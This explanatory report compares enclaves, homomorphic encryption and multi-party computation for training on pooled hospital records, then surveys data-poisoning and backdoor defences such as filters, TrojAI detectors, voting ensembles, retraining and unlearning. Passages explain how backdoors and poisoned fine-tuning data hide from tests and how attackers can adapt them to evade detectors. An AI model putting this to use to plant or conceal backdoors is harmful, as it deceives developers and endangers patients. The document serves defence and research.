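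4. The hospitals check that the signature leads back to the chip's maker and that the measurement matches the program they reviewed. This is called *attestation*.
5. If everything matches, they encrypt the key to their records with the enclave's public key and send it. Only the program inside the enclave can use it.

If the cloud company adds a line to the program that copies the records to its own disk, the measurement changes and the hospitals withhold the key. But a correct measurement shows only which program is running. If that program opens pickle files, a malicious file can still run code inside the enclave, so somebody also has to check that the program is safe.

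Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS. An attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the user believes they have verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

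### What protection costs on graphics processors

Large models train on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can extend the enclave. They start in a protected mode, encrypt their links to the main processor and to each other, and produce their own signed report.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without this protection on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs:

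| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Running Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), standard software | 1 | 34% to 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Running Qwen2.5 (72 billion), adapted software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| Running MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model | 8 | 11% longer per step |
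| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% longer per step |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer per step |

The GPUs calculate about as fast with protection as without it, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Sending a GPU one instruction takes about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. One program sent about 185 instructions for each round of tokens, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that otherwise took 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs must exchange and encrypt large amounts of data at every step.

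These tests measured how much the protection slowed processing, not whether it worked, and they used only one machine. In protected mode, the GPUs couldn't send data directly to a network card, so training across many machines would probably slow down more. The hospitals' X-ray classifier should fit on one machine, but training the largest language models takes thousands of GPUs.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

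*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without ever having the key. In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the hospital adds a random multiple of 1,001 and a small random multiple of 10:

- 2 becomes 5 × 1,001 + 20 + 2 = 5,027
- 3 becomes 8 × 1,001 + 10 + 3 = 8,021

The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 13,048. The hospital divides by 1,001, gets a remainder of 35 and reads the last digit, 5, which is 2 + 3. If the server multiplies them instead, it returns 40,321,567. Dividing that by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 286, and its last digit is 6, which is 2 × 3.

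The random part grows with each calculation. The original remainders were 22 and 13, and multiplying them gave 286. If the server multiplies by 5,027 again, the remainder should be 286 × 22 = 6,292, but a remainder can't exceed the key. The hospital gets 286 again and reads a 6 instead of a 2, the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Real systems use far larger numbers and different mathematics but have the same problem, so they need *bootstrapping*, a slow step that makes room for further calculations without decrypting anything.

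Several teams have run Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters this way. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token question on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with their open-source system, Themis. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 on eight.

Those times cover only reading the question. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Cachemir*, from measurements of each part, that generating one token takes about 97 seconds on an older A100 GPU. Bootstrapping takes more than half of that time. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens would take about two hours and 40 minutes. Without encryption, the model of similar size in Asad and Grunseid's tests took 5.5 milliseconds per token, although on a much newer GPU.

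Training would be even slower. If the hospitals had a million doctors' notes of 200 tokens each, one H100 would need almost five years to process them once at 94.5 seconds per 128 tokens. That estimate excludes calculating gradients, which training also requires.

Homomorphic encryption keeps the data secret even if the server tries to read it, but it doesn't stop the server from tampering with the result. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the instructions. In the toy example, a dishonest server could add 1 to 13,048, and the hospital would read 6 instead of 5 without noticing.

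### Splitting the data among several servers

In *multi-party computation*, several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. Many systems use secret sharing, as the filter for hidden updates did. Suppose two hospitals want to know their total number of pneumonia cases without revealing that they had 7 and 5. Each splits its number into three random shares and sends one to each of three servers, run by different organisations. Everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum:

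| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's shares | 62 | 81 | 64 | 207 | 07 |
| Second hospital's shares | 90 | 33 | 82 | 205 | 05 |
| Each server's total | 52 | 14 | 46 | 112 | 12 |

The servers publish only their totals, which give the correct answer, 12. Even together, A's and B's shares of the first hospital's number (62 and 81) reveal nothing about it, because C's share could bring the sum to any value.

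To multiply 7 by 5, the servers need shares of random numbers prepared in advance, such as 3, 2 and their product, 6. They reveal the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3, which give nothing away as long as the 3 and the 2 stay secret. Then

7 × 5 = 6 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 35

Each server can work out its own share of this, because the differences are public and it holds shares of the 6, the 2 and the random 3. The servers can use each set of random numbers only once. If they used the same 3 to hide another patient's value, the two published differences would reveal how far apart the patients' values were.

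A language model needs a very large amount of this random material. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters between two parties with one GPU each. Processing 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 gigabytes of prepared material. If a third party had to send that material over a link of one gigabyte per second, it would take another 160 seconds.

Distance also slows the calculation, because the servers constantly exchange messages. For a much smaller model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in their test setup and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower, long-distance one. Two organisations in different cities would therefore probably wait longer than 10.6 seconds for the larger model.

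Secrecy depends on the two servers not sharing what they hold. This system also assumes that both follow the protocol. Other systems can detect a server that does not, but they need extra checks.

### Protected training on poisoned data

Like a signature, an attestation report doesn't show whether the records are true, so an enclave can pass attestation and still train on X-rays that a technician mislabelled. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation don't detect false records either.

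Protecting only the training step also leaves the steps before and after it exposed. If engineers first convert the records on an ordinary server, its administrator can read them or change the glucose values. If the finished model then runs on an ordinary server, the operator can read every doctor's questions. Mo and colleagues list guarantees for the whole pipeline among the work still to be done. The finished model can still leak training data, so the hospitals may need differential privacy as well.

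Secrecy can also make poisoned data harder to find, because the cloud company can't look for odd records in data it can't read. The hospitals would have to build those checks into the program that runs inside the enclave.

### Attacks on the memory of current servers

When Intel's server processors encrypt memory, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise a value when it returns to the same address, even without decrypting it. An older method didn't have this weakness but could protect only about half a gigabyte, compared with a terabyte now.

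The TEE.fail attack, which became public in October 2025, exploited this. The attacker needs physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and a device placed between a memory module and the motherboard to record the traffic. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built such a device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

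The researchers used it to steal the key used to sign Intel's attestation reports. When Intel's software signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and each lookup depends on a few digits of the secret key. The researchers could recognise the encrypted entries, so they could tell which ones the software had fetched and piece the key together.

With the key, they could sign a false report for any computer. A hospital that checked the report would find a valid signature and send its data to a machine with no protection. The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran GPU work outside any enclave. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

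Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

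Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. The companies excluded such attacks in their documentation, but a hospital that uses an enclave because it doesn't trust the cloud company should worry about that company's staff, who can open the server. Some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors from an approved list. This helps against strangers, but the hospital must then trust whoever runs the data centre.

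More attacks followed in 2026:

- *DDRop* also requires control of the server and a device on its memory, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains. The device makes the memory ignore new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, say that it takes minutes to install. They used it to forge Intel attestation reports.
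- *Mior* needs no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor on an AMD server can prevent the processor from setting up its memory protections properly. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its reports.
- *SKYFALL* is another software attack on AMD processors, in which someone who controls the server recovers data from protected virtual machines.

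The software attacks are more worrying in one respect, because an intruder who takes over the cloud company's systems could launch them from anywhere. But manufacturers can often fix the flaws behind them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released or scheduled updates for an earlier flaw that let an administrator change how some AMD processors route memory requests. A hospital should therefore refuse to send data to a machine whose attestation report shows outdated firmware.

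### Choosing between the three

| | Enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the data's owner must trust | The chip makers, the authors of the program, and anyone who can physically reach the server | Nobody else for secrecy, but the server for correct results | At least one server not to share its data with the others |
| Measured cost | About 1% to 3% when running a well-configured model, 11% to 24% when training on eight GPUs | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, plus 160 gigabytes of prepared material |
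| Keeps data secret | Yes, unless an attack on the hardware succeeds | Yes | Yes, unless the servers collude |
| Protects the calculation from tampering | Yes, with the same exception | Not by itself | Only in versions that detect cheating |

For now, only an enclave is fast enough for the 50 hospitals to train a large model on pooled records. They should still choose a cloud company they trust not to tamper with its own servers. Multi-party computation is a better choice for small jobs such as counting cases, because a few additions take almost no time and the hospitals don't have to rely on a chip maker's key.

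## Can poisoned data be found, outvoted or removed once it is inside?

Signatures, encryption and enclaves don't remove mislabelled X-rays from the 50 hospitals' training set. The hospitals can try to find the poison, use a training method that limits how much a few false records can change the model, or repair the model afterwards. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Defences that act after training often need a small set of data known to be clean.

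### Looking for odd records

An *outlier filter* removes records that lie too far from others with the same label. Suppose a model turns each X-ray into an embedding of two numbers, and those labelled "healthy" cluster around (1, 1), mostly within a distance of 1. An X-ray of pneumonia that a technician has labelled "healthy" might lie at (5, 4), which is 5 away, so a filter with a limit of 3 removes it. The filter would also remove a correctly labelled X-ray of a child's lungs at (1, 5). An attacker who knows the limit can craft a poisoned image that lies at (2, 2) and passes the filter.

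In a large collection of web text, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a billion documents, it flags 10 million harmless ones. If the collection also contains 250 poisoned documents and the filter catches them all, only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document at one a minute would take 80 full-time reviewers about a year.

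The developer could delete all 10 million without reading them, since losing 1% of the text does little harm overall. But the deleted text would mostly be unusual, such as documents in rare languages or about rare diseases.

Poisoned documents that a filter misses are a bigger problem. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, so a filter would have had to catch at least 150 of the 250 (60%). An attacker who expects a 60% filter can plant 625 documents, and 250 will still get through. Against a filter that catches 90%, the attacker needs to plant 2,500.

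Another kind of filter compares the activations that training records produce in the trained model. A model with a backdoor may classify most "healthy" X-rays by the shape of the lungs, but the poisoned ones by the trigger. Their activations then form two separate groups, and the developer can inspect the smaller one. This becomes difficult when 250 poisoned records are hidden among half a million, because X-rays of patients with pacemakers might also form a small group.

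### Why a good test score proves little

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test records don't contain the trigger. They can also miss poison without a trigger if it affects only one kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) post-trained 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make the models mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they wrote a poem.

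In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of the 12 models did so in more than 70% of poems, and one did so in 91.5%. On unrelated tasks, the planted words appeared in only 0.47% of answers on average. Scores on three standard tests differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point, and never by more than 3.4. A developer who relied on these tests would have approved the models, but anyone who asked for a few dozen poems would probably have noticed the repetition.

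Sun and colleagues tested no dedicated defences, but the attack succeeded far less often when they trained all the weights (4.7% of the time on average) than when they trained only small adapters (43.1%). They suggest that the poison has relatively more influence on an adapter. They also used a step size ten times as large for the adapters, which may explain part of the difference.

### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

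A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the model's training data. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019, studied whether software could detect a backdoor from the model alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The organisers built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. Research teams received some of the models to study and then submitted detection programs to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. Each program had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor.

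Two approaches worked best. *Weight analysis* compares statistics about a model's weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but became much less reliable on large models. *Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program takes each possible answer in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give this answer for almost any image. If most answers require a patch of about 60 pixels but "healthy" requires only nine, the model probably has a backdoor.

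Searching for a trigger is harder in text because there are so many possible phrases. A program called BAIT searches for the attacker's reply instead. A model trained to give a fixed reply learns to predict each word of it from the words before, so once it has the first word, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word and looks for a continuation to which the model gives unusually high probability. This might not work on a backdoor that produces different wrong answers each time, since there is no fixed reply to find.

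The table shows the best trigger inversion results from seven of the rounds. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
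| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Analysing Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 12 models and every backdoor in it had to work more than 95% of the time. When the organisers ran the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors for the older question-answering models handled weaker backdoors much better, with a median loss of less than 0.05.

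Weak backdoors can still be dangerous because, like the poisoned agents described earlier, a model may meet the trigger many times.

The organisers also tested whether the hidden behaviour was visible in a language model's activations. They used *linear probes*, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth or fifth of 32 layers. But the organisers knew the triggers and had examples to train the probes on, and a hospital would have neither.

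Detectors often failed under new conditions. One team's detector did well on models from the third image round but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work each time.

### False alarms and attackers who know the detector

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. The programme's main score compares how detectors rank models, so it doesn't measure how many clean models a hospital would wrongly reject.

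Most alarms on a real hub would probably be false, as with the scanners for malicious files, because backdoors are presumably much rarer there than in TrojAI, where half the models had one. A hospital choosing between three models can reject any that the detector flags. But with a false alarm rate of 1%, a hub that removed every flagged model would lose 10,000 of every million clean ones.

The tests included some attacks designed to evade detectors. Before the round on Android apps, the organisers tried existing detectors on their own backdoors. The best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest type of attack. One team later scored 0.99 in that round, after receiving example models to learn from.

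A real attacker could do the reverse, adjusting a backdoor until it passes a published detector. Reese and colleagues list triggers that adapt to defences as a remaining problem, and say that such attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb. A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a skilled attacker has not planted a backdoor.

### Letting a thousand models vote

The alternative is to limit what a few poisoned records can do, wherever they are. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set among many separate models, which vote on each answer. It assigns each record to a model by the record's hash, so inserting or deleting a record affects only one model. If records were assigned by their position in the dataset, an attacker who inserted one at the start would shift all the others to different models.

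Suppose 1,001 models examine an X-ray, and 621 vote for pneumonia and 380 against. In the worst case, each poisoned record moves one vote to the other side:

621 − 120 = 501 and 380 + 120 = 500

So pneumonia still wins after an attacker has inserted or deleted 120 records, but 121 could reverse the result. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The new version has a different hash and may go to a different model, so one replacement can change two votes, and the result is safe against only 60 replacements.

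This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the training method and every other record. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, so an attacker with 120 records can't reverse this vote but may be able to reverse a closer one about another patient.

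### What the votes cost

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it learns less. The table shows this for handwritten digits, which are easy to recognise, and for small colour photographs, which are harder. The last column shows how many records could be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Training set | Models | Records per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records withstood |
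|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

For the photographs, using more models made both accuracy and protection worse, because the individual models became so poor that the votes were close.

Voting works much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and could withstand 392 changed labels. This could protect a hospital against a technician who enters wrong diagnoses, but it offers no guarantee if the technician can also alter the images.

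Later work improved the guarantee but did not remove the basic drawback. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, following a carefully chosen pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes about 1,000 clean examples to learn, no method can reliably withstand much more than one poisoned record per 1,000. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

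Voting can discard rare knowledge, though it doesn't raise false alarms. Suppose only 200 of the hospitals' million records show a certain lung disease. At most 200 of the 1,001 models were trained on a case, so the others can outvote them, just as they would outvote 200 poisoned models.

The hospitals could also train one model each and let the models vote. If 30 vote for pneumonia and 20 against, four dishonest hospitals could not have changed the result, however many of their own records they falsified. The children's hospital would still have only one vote, so the other hospitals could outvote it.

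### Voting on every word

Developers don't pretrain large language models this way because splitting the data would leave each model with too little. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among 1,001 models gives each about 15 billion. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The developer would also have to run all 1,001 models for every token of every answer.

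Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use voting only in post-training. They divide the post-training data among several models, which vote on each token. They also distinguish between changing an answer and making it harmful. Suppose 100 models choose the next word in a prescription, and "5" gets 60 votes, "five" gets 30 and "50" gets 10. An attacker who moves 16 votes can replace "5" with "five", which does no harm. To make "50" win, the attacker must move 26:

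60 − 26 = 34 for "5", 30 for "five" and 10 + 26 = 36 for "50"

In one setting, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee protection against a chosen harmful output in more than 90% of cases when the attacker controlled nine records and the answer had at least 20 tokens. For an agent choosing software tools, their guarantees covered changes to up to 0.5% of the data. These guarantees assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. In separate tests with practical backdoor attacks, voting lowered the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

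The method still takes a lot of computation to run. Training only part of each model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the post-training data, so if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

### Retraining and further training

Once a hospital knows which records are poisoned, the most reliable repair is to delete them and retrain the model, either from scratch or from a copy saved before it was trained on any of them. A saved copy helps only if the poisoned records entered training late. If the trainer shuffled all the records together at the start, most saved copies will already have been trained on some of the poisoned ones.

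Retraining also fails if enough poisoned data remains. Schoepf and Foster (*Potion*, 2024) point out that poisoned records nobody identified put the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 700 documents and the developer found 400, the remaining 300 would still exceed the 250 that were enough in the gibberish experiments.

Further training on clean data takes fewer resources but may leave a backdoor intact, as the experiments with agents showed. TrojAI's teams tried stronger versions. One method, *selective amnesia*, first trains the model on clean records with random labels until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor no longer works. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labeled records.

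Other teams removed suspicious weights or corrected a model's activations while it was running. The table shows two results for image classifiers and three for language models, the latter from a late 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard. The last column shows accuracy for the image classifiers and the score on a general knowledge test for the language models.

| Backdoored models | Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Ordinary test score afterwards |
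|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Removing weights | 24% | 71% |
| Image classifiers | Correcting activations | 7% | 96% |
| Language models | The organisers' example entry | 76% | 59% |
| Language models | The entry with the best overall score | 66% | 58% |
| Language models | The entry that weakened backdoors most | 41% | 25% |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing. The entry with that score had ruined the models, and the backdoors still worked 41% of the time. The good result for image classifiers came from a program trained on 144 other models with known patch triggers, so it may do worse against unfamiliar kinds of trigger. It also suppressed the backdoor's effects without removing the backdoor from the weights.

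Repairing a model that was never poisoned can also harm it. Removing weights left clean image classifiers 51% accurate, while correcting activations left them 98% accurate. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be certain it is gone.

### Unlearning the poisoned records

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular records without retraining. The simplest method reverses the training step. In the one-weight model from the first section, a false label moved the weight from 0 to −0.05. The model's prediction for that record is now 0.4875, so the gradient is also 0.4875. Training subtracted a tenth of the gradient, so unlearning adds a tenth, which moves the weight almost back to 0, to about −0.001.

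In a real model, thousands of training steps follow the one that used the false record, and each depends on the weights that step left behind. Reversing that step afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the later steps, so the result only approximates a model that never saw the record.

Developers first designed unlearning for privacy. When a patient asks for deletion, for example, the hospital knows exactly which records to remove, but a defender often doesn't know exactly which records are poisoned. *Delta-Influence* (2024) credits Pawelczyk and colleagues with drawing attention to this difficulty. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where the defender has identified only some of the poison. It lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

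Unlearning can fail even when the defender knows all the poisoned records. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier trained with wrong labels. One preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 records but not when unlearning 5,000. Results also varied between wrong labels and backdoors, so a method that works against one attack may not work against another.

An attacker who expects unlearning can also slow it down. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records designed to do this. The attacker contributes them and later asks for their deletion, which forces the hospital to spend far more computing time than it had planned.

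### Using provenance records to narrow the search

Signed provenance records can make the remaining poisoned data much easier to find. Suppose a doctor discovers ten mislabelled X-rays among the network's million records. Rereading all of them, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours. But if the records show that all ten came from one technician in January, the network may have only 340 X-rays to check, which would take about 28 hours.

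The network could also delete all 340 records without working out which are false. It would lose 0.034% of its data, and retraining would then remove all of that technician's poison. Deleting the whole batch avoids the main weakness of retraining and unlearning, which is that both depend on a complete list of poisoned records.

This works only if the records show something that the poisoned data have in common, such as a technician's login or a single compromised upload. Comments that an attacker posted on thousands of websites under different names would be much harder to trace, and so would the paid patients who recite invented symptoms at many clinics. The ten known cases might then lead the network only to those ten sources.
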